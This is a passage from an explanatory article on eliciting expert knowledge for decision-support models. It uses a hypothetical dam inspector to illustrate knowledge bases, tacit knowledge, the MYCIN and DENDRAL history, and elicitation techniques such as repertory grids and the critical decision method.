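# Eliciting expert knowledge for decision-support models: knowledge engineers, coaching sessions and tacit knowledge

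## Experts, knowledge engineers and decision-support models

Knowledge elicitation means getting knowledge from an expert, through questions, set tasks or observation, so that other people or a computer can use it. Much of this work goes into decision-support models, which help someone decide by ranking options, giving a diagnosis or estimating probabilities. Some of these models use only measurements, while others contain the judgement of people who have done a job for decades, often because nobody has collected data that could replace it.

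The field began with the expert systems of the 1970s, computer programs meant to solve problems in one subject as well as a human specialist. *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt's practical guide to knowledge elicitation, traces these systems to a shift in artificial intelligence research away from the search for general principles of intelligent behaviour. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum held that experts perform well because they know a great deal about their own field. A program needed the same knowledge to match them, and builders of these systems came to call the step of acquiring it the bottleneck.

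### The inspector, the ministry and the dams

In a hypothetical case, a ministry owns two hundred ageing earth dams and can afford to repair ten a year. It wants a model that ranks the dams, so that the choice no longer depends on who argues most forcefully at the budget meeting. The person who knows most about the dams is an inspector with thirty years' experience, who will retire in two years. She can look at a wet patch on the downstream slope and tell whether to worry, usually within a minute or two.

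Real dam owners face much the same problem. The United States has over 90,000 dams in varying condition, according to *Needs for Portfolio Risk Assessment of Aging Dams in the United States*, and too little money to repair them all at once. *Prioritization of Ten Embankment Dams According to Physical Deficiencies* describes how Massachusetts ranked ten of its dams from engineers' visual inspection reports. Michigan had 219 dams to sort through, and the engineering firm GEI Consultants reports that the state held structured workshops, with training for the specialists and for the recorders who wrote down their judgements.

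In the invented case, the inspector is the **expert**, the person whose knowledge goes into the model. She does not know how the model will use her answers, so she cannot tell which of them matter or how precise they need to be. *Information Operations Recognition* (Dodonov, Lande and colleagues, 2017), a book on detecting propaganda campaigns, treats this as normal. It describes experts as specialists in narrow fields who are generally unfamiliar with decision-support methods.

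The **decision-maker** is the official who will sign the repair budget. He knows how much money there is and what the ministry wants from it. He cannot judge a wet slope and probably does not know the mathematics, so he must act on a ranking he cannot check himself.

The **knowledge engineer** questions the inspector and puts her answers into the form the model needs. He understands rules, weights and probabilities but may never have stood on a dam. Shadbolt considers this typical of the people who build such systems. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) describe the resulting problem in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, drawing on their work on a medical expert system at Stanford. When an expert who does not understand computers works with an engineer who does not know the subject, they often fail to notice their misunderstandings until the finished system makes mistakes.

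*An elicitation process to quantify Bayesian networks for dam failure analysis* (Verzobio, El-Awady and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest real counterpart to the inspector's case, a project that aimed to estimate the chance of failure at the Mountain Chute Dam in Ontario. Two analysts shared the knowledge engineer's job, one who knew elicitation and one who knew failure analysis. They had hoped for three experts (in structural stability, the environment and system design) but found only one, an engineer who monitored the station's operations and knew a reasonable amount about all three subjects. The interview took about two hours. The engineer accepted the analysts' draft of the model almost unchanged, and they later suspected that it had seemed too polished for him to challenge. A knowledge base can therefore contain much of the knowledge engineer's thinking as well as the expert's.

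### Three forms of knowledge base

The knowledge base is the part of the model that stores what the expert supplied. It commonly takes one of three forms, and each requires the inspector to answer a different kind of question.

An **if-then rule** ties a conclusion to the conditions that justify it. For the dams, one might read:

> IF the seepage at the foot of the dam is cloudy AND the flow has grown since the last visit, THEN put the dam in the top repair class.

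Cloudy water matters because it may be carrying soil out from inside the dam, which engineers call piping. ONCOCIN, the Stanford system of Suwa and colleagues, held rules of this kind for cancer treatment. One set a drug dose at 75 percent of the previous dose if the patient was restarting after an aborted cycle and the blood counts gave no reason for a reduction. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it without knowing the rest of the program.

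A **weighted criteria hierarchy** breaks a main goal into sub-goals and factors and gives each a weight. Its top line for the dams might be:

> Danger of failure = 0.4 × piping + 0.3 × overtopping + 0.2 × sliding + 0.1 × surface erosion.

Each of the four breaks down into things an inspector can look at. The inspector supplies the weights, usually by comparing factors two at a time. Dodonov and colleagues call this kind of weighted hierarchy a "knowledge base".

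A full-sized version exists for real dams. Andersen, Chouinard and Foltz (1999), in *Condition Rating Procedures for Earth and Rockfill Embankment Dams*, set out a method that the US Army Corps of Engineers and the utility Hydro-Québec developed with a panel of dam safety experts. The panel started from four ways in which a dam can fail, worked down to eight adverse conditions that lead to failure, and then to ten "defence groups", the parts of a dam that prevent those conditions. People who know a particular dam rate how important each defence group is there (the ratings add up to 1) and what condition it is in, from 0 to 100. The priority of a repair is then

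priority = consequence factor × importance × (100 − condition) / 100

where the consequence factor is 1.00 if a failure would probably kill someone, and 0.01 if no one should die and the losses would fall mainly on the owner. Suppose that on one dangerous dam the foundation filters have an importance of 0.3 and a condition of 40, while the spillway has an importance of 0.1 and a condition of 20. The filters score 0.18 and the spillway 0.08. The ministry should repair the filters first, although the spillway is in worse shape. Move the same dam to an empty valley and both scores fall a hundredfold. That factor does less work in practice than one might expect, since about 80 percent of the Corps's dams are in the most dangerous class anyway.

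A **table of conditional probabilities** gives the chance of one thing for each combination of the things that influence it. Verzobio and colleagues explain the idea with a small network in which flood severity affects water pressure, and both affect seepage. With invented numbers, the seepage table could look like this:

| Flood | Water pressure | Chance of seepage |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | 30% |
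| Severe | Normal | 10% |
| Normal | High | 15% |
| Normal | Normal | 2% |

Say the inspector also puts the chance of a severe flood at 10 percent, and the chance of high pressure at 70 percent in a severe flood and 20 percent otherwise. Multiplying along each path and adding up gives the overall chance of seepage:

(0.1 × 0.7 × 0.30) + (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.10) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.15) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.065

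The calculation also works from effect to cause. If an inspector finds seepage, the chance that the flood was severe rises from 10 percent to about 37 percent (0.024 / 0.065). Rules and weights do not give this result as directly, which is a large part of the appeal of such networks.

The drawback is the number of questions the expert must answer. A factor with *n* causes, each in one of two states, needs 2ⁿ lines in its probability table, so five causes require 32 separate judgements. The Mountain Chute network had 24 variables, and the analysts allowed each only two states to keep the work manageable. The questions are also strange to a working engineer. The engineer they consulted was uneasy with percentiles, so the analysts asked some of the questions again in words such as "highly likely".

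### What the inspector cannot say

All three forms need answers in words or numbers, which experts often cannot give. Knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words is usually called **tacit knowledge**. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." People now quote his later version, that we can know more than we can tell.

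Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small muscular movements to stay upright, and could not describe those movements. Polanyi thought that people recognise faces and doctors diagnose diseases in the same way, which is why a student who has memorised the symptoms still has to learn at the bedside. The inspector similarly attends to the dam while relying on the colour of the grass, the give of the ground under her boots and perhaps much else. Polanyi's account implies that if she turned her full attention to the grass, she would momentarily lose her sense of the dam as a whole.

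An interview can also miss **knowledge that nobody has asked for yet**, which is not tacit in this sense. The inspector may know that one contractor in the 1970s laid bad filters in eleven of the dams, and would mention it at once if the subject came up. Suwa and colleagues found similar gaps in ONCOCIN's knowledge base. They wrote a program that searched it for missing rules and found several that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

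Other knowledge is **hard to verbalise**. Shadbolt describes experts who learned something in words as students, then used it so often that it became automatic. When asked for a reason, they say that they don't know how they do it or that it is obviously right. Some give a valid decision and then invent a justification for it. This is worse than no answer, because the knowledge engineer adds the invented reason to the knowledge base without noticing that anything is missing. Polanyi acknowledged that people can make some of this knowledge explicit by switching their attention to the details, as motion studies do with physical skills.

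And some knowledge **may be impossible to verbalise**. Polanyi cites an experiment by the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and his collaborators in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so they could not have described it in an interview. The researchers detected the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times, which shows that what a person cannot say can sometimes be recorded by other means. Polanyi also argued more generally that any instruction leaves a gap that learners must close by their own intelligent effort, and that what they discover in doing so is something the teacher could not tell them. Sociologists have since drawn finer distinctions within this kind of knowledge. It is unclear how much of the inspector's skill is impossible to verbalise, and the knowledge engineer cannot tell from his notes, because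 they don't show whether she left something out or was unable to say it.

### What makes a knowledge base good

Whatever the inspector does manage to say, someone has to judge the result. Four tests matter.

**Completeness** means that the knowledge base covers every situation in which the decision-maker will need an answer. For rules, Suwa and colleagues defined a gap exactly, as a situation that calls for a conclusion no rule supplies. Their program listed every combination of the conditions mentioned in the rules and flagged those without a rule. In one example, three conditions with two values each made eight combinations, two of which had no rule. An expert then had to review the list, because some combinations cannot occur (their example is a pregnant man). This kind of check covers only conditions that some rule already contains, so it would not reveal that animal burrows were missing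 if the inspector had never mentioned them.

**Internal consistency** means that the parts of a knowledge base do not contradict each other, though they may still be wrong. Two rules conflict if they apply in the same situation and give different results. Suwa and colleagues also looked for rules that duplicate each other and for rules that only add a restriction to another rule. These may be harmless, but in a system that adds up evidence they can cause the same evidence to be counted twice. In a hierarchy, a contradiction arises if the inspector ranks filters above spillways, spillways above slope protection, and slope protection above filters. A program can find suspect rules by comparing them, but Suwa and colleagues had an expert decide which were real errors, since that generally takes some knowledge of the subject.

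Most people would first want to know about **accuracy against outcomes**, meaning whether the dams at the top of the list really get into trouble more often than those at the bottom. Dams fail so rarely that the ministry could wait decades for an answer. Verzobio and colleagues estimated a 1.35 percent chance that the main dam at Mountain Chute would fail in some required operation over 100 years, or roughly 1 in 7,400 a year. They found this satisfactory because it was close to the 1 in 10,000 expected from the way such dams are designed. But the two figures would agree just as well if the design standard and the engineer were wrong in the same direction. The meeting also ran out of time before the engineer could comment on the final figures. Xu and Zhang had stronger evidence in *Diagnosis of Geotechnical Failure Causes Using Bayesian Networks*, because they took their conditional probabilities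 from records of 993 embankment dams in China that had developed faults. These records are a better guide, though, to what causes trouble than to how often sound dams run into it.

The last test is the model's **effect on the user's decisions**, meaning whether the official picks better repairs with it than without it. The experts behind the Corps's method saw little use in a single number for a dam's condition and worried that people would mistake it for a safety index, so they concentrated on ranked lists of deficiencies. Headquarters nevertheless asked to delay publication and training while it reviewed the draft. After two rounds of edits, its engineering office was still not satisfied, though according to Andersen and colleagues it could not name the remaining problems precisely enough for anyone to fix them. Meanwhile, Hydro-Québec was introducing the method for all its embankment dams.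 Both organisations had the same procedure, so testing its contents would not have predicted their different responses.

### Where the views part

People who have thought about this work since the 1970s disagree about how the ministry should proceed. Some think the inspector can supply most of what is missing if the knowledge engineer asks the right questions. Others think she and the engineer have to build the knowledge together, because she has no finished body of it to collect. A third group holds that part of her expertise cannot be written down, so any knowledge base will fall short of her. A more practical group would have her judge many real dams and infer the rules or weights from her decisions, whatever reasons she gives for them. Still others would teach her the decision method in a coaching session before asking her anything.

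These views differ on four factual questions. The first is how much experts leave out, and whether the questioning technique changes that. The second is whether training experts improves the judgements they give. The third is whether the work needs a human knowledge engineer, now that a language model can conduct an interview. The fourth is how the process affects people's trust in the model and the quality of the knowledge base.

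## The view that the right questions bring the knowledge out

In the oldest of these views, the inspector already has the knowledge, mostly as rules of thumb, and the knowledge engineer has to find the questions that bring it out. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in which the builders of the medical program MYCIN looked back on their methods, defines the work as "the transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise" from a source to a program.

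People who hold this view know that experts cannot always explain themselves. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing," which is very close to Polanyi's view. But Feigenbaum was more hopeful. He thought a second person could uncover this private knowledge by painstaking analysis, as long as the expert was working on a large number of specific problems. For example, an inspector who cannot say how she judges wet slopes in general may well be able to say why a particular slope worries her.

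### DENDRAL and the bottleneck

Feigenbaum's confidence came from the work of a group at Stanford that had been building such programs since 1965. The first, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules, mainly from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample's molecules with fast electrons and records the fragments. For one amine (a nitrogen compound), the program's knowledge of how molecules break up left more than 1.25 million possible structures. When the group added a simple theory of nuclear magnetic resonance, a second kind of measurement, only the correct structure remained.

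Results like this strengthened Feigenbaum's belief in specialist knowledge, but relying on it also limited what DENDRAL could do. When DENDRAL worked from instrument data, it rivalled expert chemists only on the few families of molecules for which his chemist colleagues had supplied their knowledge.

So everything depended on getting knowledge into the program, and that was slow. Early versions of DENDRAL held the atomic weight of carbon inside the program code, so adding a new element meant writing new code. The group learned to store facts and rules separately, where people could change them without touching the rest of the program. This made editing easier, but finding out what the rules were remained the bottleneck.

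The term "knowledge engineering" came out of a conversation in 1968. Feigenbaum described DENDRAL to Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence, who called the work "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum thought the phrase clever but unpronounceable, and shortened it. As Feigenbaum conceived the role, a knowledge engineer worked intensively with the expert, looked for a programming technique that fitted what the expert said, and invented one if nothing did.

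### One rule and its number

MYCIN, which grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Feigenbaum prints one of its rules, number 85. In plainer words:

> IF the sample came from the blood, AND the organism is gram-negative (as shown by a standard laboratory stain), AND it is rod-shaped, AND the patient's defences are weakened, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

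The 0.6 is a **certainty factor**, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The maximum, 1, means certainty, and negative values count against the conclusion. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by the MYCIN team, they saw the need for it as soon as they wrote the first few rules. Their two main experts, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, kept using words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to".

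The program treated a set of conditions as being only as certain as the weakest of them. If a doctor is 0.7 sure that the patient's defences are weakened, and certain of everything else, rule 85 contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Suppose another rule supports the same organism with 0.4. The program combines the two by letting the second close part of the gap that the first left open:

0.42 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.65

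The program treated any conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as unknown. At first it calculated this factor by subtracting the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a diagnosis to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 then left 0.199, and the program dropped a diagnosis that nearly all the evidence favoured. In about 1977 the team began dividing the difference by one minus the smaller of the two figures, which gives about 0.99 in the same case. Every rule in such a case might accurately record what an expert believed, so no amount of skilled questioning would have found the mistake, which lay in how the program combined the rules. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later concluded that networks of conditional probabilities overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

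Knowledge engineers entered each rule in a short exchange at the keyboard. For rule 200 in the 1974 version, the engineer typed, in near-English, that if an organism was a gram-negative rod, grew without oxygen, came from the blood and had probably entered through the gut, then it was probably a *Bacteroides*. The program prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the engineer typed 9. The program then printed its own version of the rule for approval, with "gram-negative rod" split into separate conditions for stain and shape.

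The number was often the hardest part to supply. In February 1976 the team argued by e-mail about the meningitis rules Victor Yu was writing. Yu gave many weak signs factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, so that several together would pass the 0.2 threshold but none would alone. He had set this scale by adjusting his numbers until they worked with the threshold and the combining formula. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody can weigh a sign without knowing what else is true of the patient. A rule too weak to stand alone did not seem to him to be knowledge at all. Jan Aikins, another member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could still add a meningitis rule without damaging the system.

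It was also unclear what the number meant. A rule for burn patients gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so its factor combined how likely the organism was with how serious it would be. An inspector who rates a dam at 0.8 could easily be mixing likelihood and seriousness in the same way.

In MYCIN's case, most of this mattered less than one would think from the e-mails. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. The recommended treatment changed in none of the cases when they used steps of 0.2, and in three when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1. The exact factors mattered less partly because one drug covers many organisms, so a wrong diagnosis may still lead to the right prescription. The ministry's repair list might be more sensitive to such changes, because a list that stops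 after the tenth dam can change whenever the tenth and eleventh swap places.

### Correcting the rules on cases

Most rules did not come out right the first time. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a loop that the expert and the knowledge engineer went round again and again:

1. The expert says which rules to add or change.
2. The knowledge engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the change has spoiled anything.
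4. If it has, the two discuss it and start again.
5. The expert tries new cases until one goes wrong, and they go back to the beginning.
6. They stop when a substantial number of cases have gone through without trouble.

The team kept a library of test cases that the computer could run overnight, and recorded how each batch of changes altered the advice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* attributes much of the early success to Edward Shortliffe, the medical student who wrote the first version. He quickly built a working prototype, which let Cohen and Axline see the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting and kept them interested.

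A companion program called TEIRESIAS had the expert correct rules while working on a single case. When he disagreed with a diagnosis, it led him back through the reasoning to the step he thought was wrong, helped him change or add a rule there, and ran the case again. In the dam version, the model puts a dam in the lowest repair class and the inspector objects. She traces the steps back to the one that counts the seepage as clear. "Someone took that sample in August, after a dry month," she says. "You can't call it clear until you've seen it with the reservoir full." Her explanation supplies a condition missing from the rule.

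This is the best argument for the transfer view. The inspector does not have to know what she has left out, because a wrong answer on a familiar dam will bring it to mind. But the method needs cases on which she trusts her own judgement, and it finds only the gaps that those cases touch. The team considered the TEIRESIAS experiment highly successful, but their infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

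The team also had to qualify two of its initial assumptions. The first was that rules would be independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the others. In practice, some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly so that they could set the new certainty factor relative to theirs. The second was that the expert could ignore how the program combined its rules. Yu plainly could not, and *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that a rule writer sometimes has to understand how the program will use the rule and what effect it will have, which is close to the argument for coaching sessions.

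### How far the transfer succeeded

Feigenbaum gives his best figures for PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Knowledge engineers and a lung specialist worked through 100 cases chosen to cover the range of disease. The specialist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. They produced 55 rules, which no medical textbook contained. The specialist worked on the project for less than 50 hours.

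The team then tested PUFF on 150 cases it had not used to build the program. PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. Comparing the program with the person on new cases is about the right way to test whether knowledge can move from one to the other, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the person was right.

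*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a harder test of MYCIN, using ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all of them without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the faculty specialists, 62.5 percent for the best of them and 30 percent for the student.

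The trial covered only ten cases, and the people who ran it had also built the program, although a physician unfamiliar with its methods and its meningitis rules chose the patients. A bigger problem with crediting the questioning is that, according to Yu and colleagues, the knowledge base also drew on published case series and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals.

Both programs also started from evidence already recorded in words or numbers. A machine measured the air flow for PUFF, and MYCIN worked from a written summary of each patient. The inspector's skill begins earlier, when she notices that one patch of grass is the wrong green. The Stanford results are good evidence that an expert can pass on how she reasons from described findings, but the ministry can't tell from them whether she can also pass on how she makes those findings.

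### Interviews with a plan

Shadbolt observes that almost everyone starts with an interview. An interview without an agenda builds rapport and gives the knowledge engineer a broad view of the subject. But the expert may exaggerate the importance of some topics, talk about them at length and skip others, and the notes are hard to put together afterwards. From the 1980s, psychologists such as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Nancy Cooke, Mike Burton and Shadbolt developed or studied more structured techniques, each intended to reach knowledge that ordinary conversation tends to miss.

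The simplest of these is the **structured interview**. The expert spends about ten minutes outlining the task, the possible outcomes, what they depend on and the main rules. The engineer then asks about each rule in turn, using mostly a fixed set of questions. "Why would you do that?" turns a remark into a rule. "Is that always the case?" reveals the rule's limits, and "What if it were not?" produces rules for other situations.

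Suppose the inspector says she always looks at the drain outlets first. The engineer asks why, and she explains that a blocked drain lets water build up inside the dam. He asks whether that is always so, and she says no, because some of the older dams never had drains. After two questions, he has a rule and an exception to it. He gets a transcript that is fairly easy to analyse, but he has learned only what she can put into words while sitting in an office.

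### Thinking aloud

In **thinking aloud**, the expert talks while doing the job, and the engineer records everything. For example, an inspector walking along the foot of a dam might say, "Greener here. Soft. But it rained on Tuesday, so that might be all it is. No, it's dry further along, and that's the same slope." The engineer doesn't interrupt, though he may remind her to keep talking if she falls silent. Later he breaks the transcript into small pieces and looks for the rules behind them. Here he would find that she compares a wet patch with the rest of the slope to decide whether rain explains it. She might never have thought to mention this in an interview.

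The technique is meant to show the order in which an expert does things, and when and how she uses what she knows. It also helps check whether people do what they say they do. It makes sense to use it at the dam because people remember things best in the setting where they learned them.

Having experts talk while they work takes a lot of time, though more of the engineer's than the expert's. Shadbolt recommends one or two short practice sessions on a simple task, because talking freely while working is a skill in itself. The real sessions should be short too, since doing both at once is tiring. Analysing even a few sentences from a geologist examining one rock takes a great deal of work, so a project can cover only a few cases and has to choose them carefully.

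Talking through a task can also make an expert perform it worse, as Polanyi's account of attention would suggest. A driver who thinks about the gears drives worse, and some expert judgement may suffer in the same way. Knowledge engineers can instead film the inspector working in silence and have her explain the recording afterwards, or have a second inspector comment while she works. Both methods let her concentrate, but the explanation may then give the wrong reason for what she did.

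### Going back through one hard incident

Klein and his colleagues developed the **critical decision method** for people who have to assess a situation quickly, such as firefighters, military planners and intensive care staff. It starts with one real incident in which the expert's judgement affected the outcome. The expert describes the incident, and then the interviewer takes her back through it three times.

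Say the inspector chooses an evening when she ordered the operators to lower a reservoir. On the first pass, she and the interviewer build a timeline and mark the decisions. She arrived at four, rang the control room at five and had the valves open by seven.

In the second pass, the engineer asks about each of those points in more detail, including what she was seeing, hearing or smelling when she decided to ring. "It was quiet," she says. "There's a drain on the left side that always runs, and it had stopped." He asks whether it reminded her of anything, and she describes another dam where a drain had stopped a week before the slope began to slump.

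On the third pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks what the inspector would have done if the drain had been running. "Then I'd have gone home and come back in the morning," the inspector says. The interviewer then asks what a new inspector would have done. "Missed it," the inspector says. "You don't notice something has stopped unless you know it usually runs."

The method is good at bringing out details like those in her answers: the missing thing she took as a cue, the earlier case that gave it meaning, and the point at which she would have decided differently. A ten-minute outline of how to inspect a dam would probably include none of them.

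A session lasts around two hours and covers one incident. Shadbolt warns that people with heavy workloads sometimes merge several events into one, then become confused when the interviewer asks for a timeline. The method suits people who see a problem through, because someone who handles only one part of a shared task may never learn whether their judgement was right. Practitioners now commonly group this method, thinking aloud and related techniques as **cognitive task analysis**.

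### Asking how two differ from a third

Other techniques, which Shadbolt calls "contrived", have experts do things they would never do at work. He says that experts are often suspicious of these techniques and feel they are doing badly at them, but in his experience an expert's opinion of a technique does not predict what it will yield.

The **repertory grid** comes from personality psychology, where psychologists used it to find out how people see the others in their lives. The engineer shows the expert three items and asks which two are alike and how the third differs. Her answer becomes a scale, and she rates all the other items on it. Then the engineer picks another three.

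With the dams Ashby, Birk and Denholm in front of her, the inspector pairs the last two at once. "Same contractor," she says. "He laid terrible filters." The comparison has brought up the contractor without the engineer having to know that he existed. A few more rounds might give this grid, with invented ratings from 1 (the left-hand description) to 5 (the right-hand one):

| Scale | Ashby | Birk | Crowden | Denholm | Elsdon |
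|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear seepage – cloudy seepage | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Good filters – bad filters | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Even grass – lush patches | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Visited daily – seldom visited | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Not worried – very worried | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

A simple way to compare two dams is to add up the differences between their columns. Birk and Denholm differ by 5 points out of a possible 20, so they are 75 percent alike, while Ashby and Birk differ by 13 and are 35 percent alike. Rows can be compared in the same way. Cloudy seepage and worry differ by one point, so they are 95 percent alike, which suggests a rule linking the two.

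The exceptions are often more useful than the matches. Elsdon has bad filters, yet the inspector is hardly worried, so the engineer asks why. "They put a gravel bank against the foot in 1996," she says. "It does the filters' job." Any rule about bad filters now has to account for whether there is such a bank.

The grid records how she sees these dams, so its patterns cannot show what causes what. For example, the most worrying dam gets a visit every day, presumably because the ministry sends people to the dams that already worry her. A reader could mistake the visits for the cause of the danger.

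The grid is meant to uncover distinctions that an expert relies on without having listed them. In Shadbolt's example, an astronomer's ratings of the planets grouped Jupiter with Saturn, then Uranus with Neptune, then joined the two pairs into what an astronomer would recognise as the gas giants. Working out a grid by hand was very slow in the 1950s. Computers now do the calculations as the expert enters ratings, and some programs also present the questions. The number of ratings still grows quickly, from 25 here to 200 for twenty dams on ten scales. Twenty dams also allow 1,140 groups of three, so in practice the session ends when the expert can think of no new way to tell the dams apart.

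### Laddering, sorting and twenty questions

**Laddering** maps how an expert's ideas fit together by moving up, down and across from a starting point. The engineer starts with "serious wet patches" and moves down a level by asking for examples. The inspector names patches that carry soil and patches that grow when the reservoir rises. The engineer moves back up by asking what those have in common, and she says that the reservoir is feeding them, while the harmless ones are just rain. When he asks how she can tell, she says the serious ones get bigger a day or two after the water level goes up.

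The engineer draws the map as he and the expert talk. This suits someone who wants a weighted criteria hierarchy, because "fed by the reservoir" can go straight in as a factor with its signs underneath. Shadbolt finds the technique very powerful in subjects with a clear structure. Drawing during the session saves some analysis, though the engineer still needs a recording to go back to. He also has to make choices that the expert may not notice. In one session with a geologist, the engineer drew "coarse-grained" as a class of rock, when he could just as well have made it a property of each rock.

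**Card sorting** is quicker. The engineer writes one item on each card, or uses photographs, and the expert sorts them into piles and names each pile. She then sorts them again by a different principle, and repeats this until she can't think of another. With photographs, sorting is one of the few techniques that start from what an expert sees. Given thirty photographs of wet slopes, the inspector might sort them first by the colour of the water and then by height on the slope. The third time, she makes a pile she calls "go back tomorrow". She has never mentioned that category aloud, and the engineer can now ask what the pictures in it have in common.

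Shadbolt describes a geologist who sorted 18 rocks into piles in seven different ways. The piles translate directly into rules, but the rules are clumsy. The one for andesite has seven conditions, several of them probably redundant. Three of the rocks (dunite, lherzolite and peridotite) went into the same pile every time, so the sorting had not revealed what distinguishes them, and an engineer would know to ask about it.

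The results also need checking against other sessions. Dacite is fine-grained in the sorting but medium-grained in the laddering session that Shadbolt prints, which may have involved a different geologist. Anyone who had used only one of the two techniques would have put a rule into the knowledge base without suspecting a problem.

A variant of **twenty questions** is meant to reveal the order in which an expert looks for information. The engineer thinks of a particular dam and tells the inspector almost nothing about it. The inspector asks "How old is it?", then "Is the reservoir full?", and only after that "Where is the water coming out?" Her questions show what she considers worth knowing first. A program that asks for the right facts in an order no inspector would follow may put its users off. The engineer has to prepare the case and a sheet of answers beforehand, and must know the subject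 well enough to understand the questions. Two experts can question each other instead, although Shadbolt has seen them set extremely difficult cases to test each other.

### Teaching it back

In **teachback**, the engineer explains his understanding to the expert, who corrects him until she accepts his version. He might say, "Cloudy water means trouble, and clear water can wait." She replies, "Clear water that has doubled since last month worries me more than a bit of cloud that's been there for ten years." He changes the rule and explains it again.

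Explaining the knowledge back to the expert is meant to catch misunderstandings, and it can also bring out knowledge that the expert thought too obvious to mention. It takes at least one more conversation, after the engineer has worked his notes into something he can explain. The presentation matters a lot, because a rough spoken explanation with a mistake in it may get a more honest response than a polished draft like the one at Mountain Chute.

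### Choosing among the techniques

Shadbolt recommends combining several techniques in a programme, since each seems to elicit some kinds of knowledge better than others. The choice also depends on the expert, and he describes three types. Academics organise their subject well and like explaining it, but may be remote from everyday problems. Practitioners think in cases. "Samurai" simply perform, and tend to respond to any interview by demonstrating.

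The inspector is a practitioner. A sensible plan might start with an hour or two of structured interview, so that the engineer learns the vocabulary. He could then go through several of her worst incidents, sort photographs with her, and walk a few dams with her while she thinks aloud. He would use teachback after each round of analysis and finish by running the model on dams she knows well.

By the time Shadbolt wrote his guide, he had stopped describing this work as transfer. He says that the engineer builds a model, and he calls the idea of mining knowledge from an expert's head "crude and rather naive".

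## The view that expert and engineer build the knowledge together

William Clancey, the student who had objected to Victor Yu's small certainty factors, was among those who gave up the idea of transfer. In *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity*, Clancey (1997) recalls that between 1974 and 1987 he and his colleagues thought a body of rules could do what an expert physician does. They knew that the physician had knowledge that the program lacked, but assumed it consisted of more rules.

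In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), Clancey explained why he had changed his mind. He argued that knowledge engineers build models, "often for the first time". He thought the word "bottleneck" had misled people because it suggests that finished concepts are waiting to pass through a narrow channel. On this view, the inspector and the engineer produce a description of ageing dams that did not exist before they met, in the inspector's head or anywhere else. Some dialogue systems go further and treat the conversation itself as the knowledge base.

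He argues that a knowledge base describes its subject matter, as MYCIN's rules describe infections and the ministry's would describe dams. The expert tells the engineer how such things behave, and he can use what she says without reproducing the way she thinks. She also lacks the kind of notation a program needs. The inspector has never thought of piping as 0.4 of the danger of failure, so the engineer who writes "0.4 × piping" has supplied the scale, the multiplication sign and the idea that dangers add up.

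Clancey also made a more radical claim, that knowledge is something an observer attributes to a person to explain what she regularly does. When the engineer notes that the inspector "rules out rain first", he is summarising her behaviour on a number of slopes. In Clancey's view, looking for that rule inside her head would be like looking for a university among the members of its colleges, an example he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Some AI researchers replied that few of them held the view he was attacking. A knowledge engineer doesn't have to settle the matter. The inspector probably does carry some ready-made rules, since she produced the one about blocked drains as soon as someone asked. The engineer only needs much of the structure around such rules to form during the work.

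The expert is still just as useful on this view. Clancey tells of a Stanford computer that crashed every autumn, when the first October rains wet the phone lines to Santa Cruz and overwhelmed the machine with false signals. Replacing circuit boards could not have fixed the problem. It took someone who had watched the machine in its surroundings for years, and the inspector knows her dams in the same way. She has seen what thirty winters did to the drains, which the drawings show only as they should work.

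The modelling view caught on partly because rule-based systems were hard to maintain. Studer, Benjamins and Fensel, in a 1998 survey also called *Knowledge Engineering*, point out that MYCIN's rules mixed facts about diseases with strategy, such as considering common causes first. Kingston (2007), in *Multi-Perspective Modeling for Knowledge Management and Knowledge Engineering*, adds that coding an expert's answers straight into a growing prototype was quick but produced systems that were hard to check or maintain. These problems are a good reason to organise the answers before programming them, but weaker evidence about what experts have in their heads, because even a finished body of knowledge would become disordered if someone copied it down unsorted.

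### Templates in KADS

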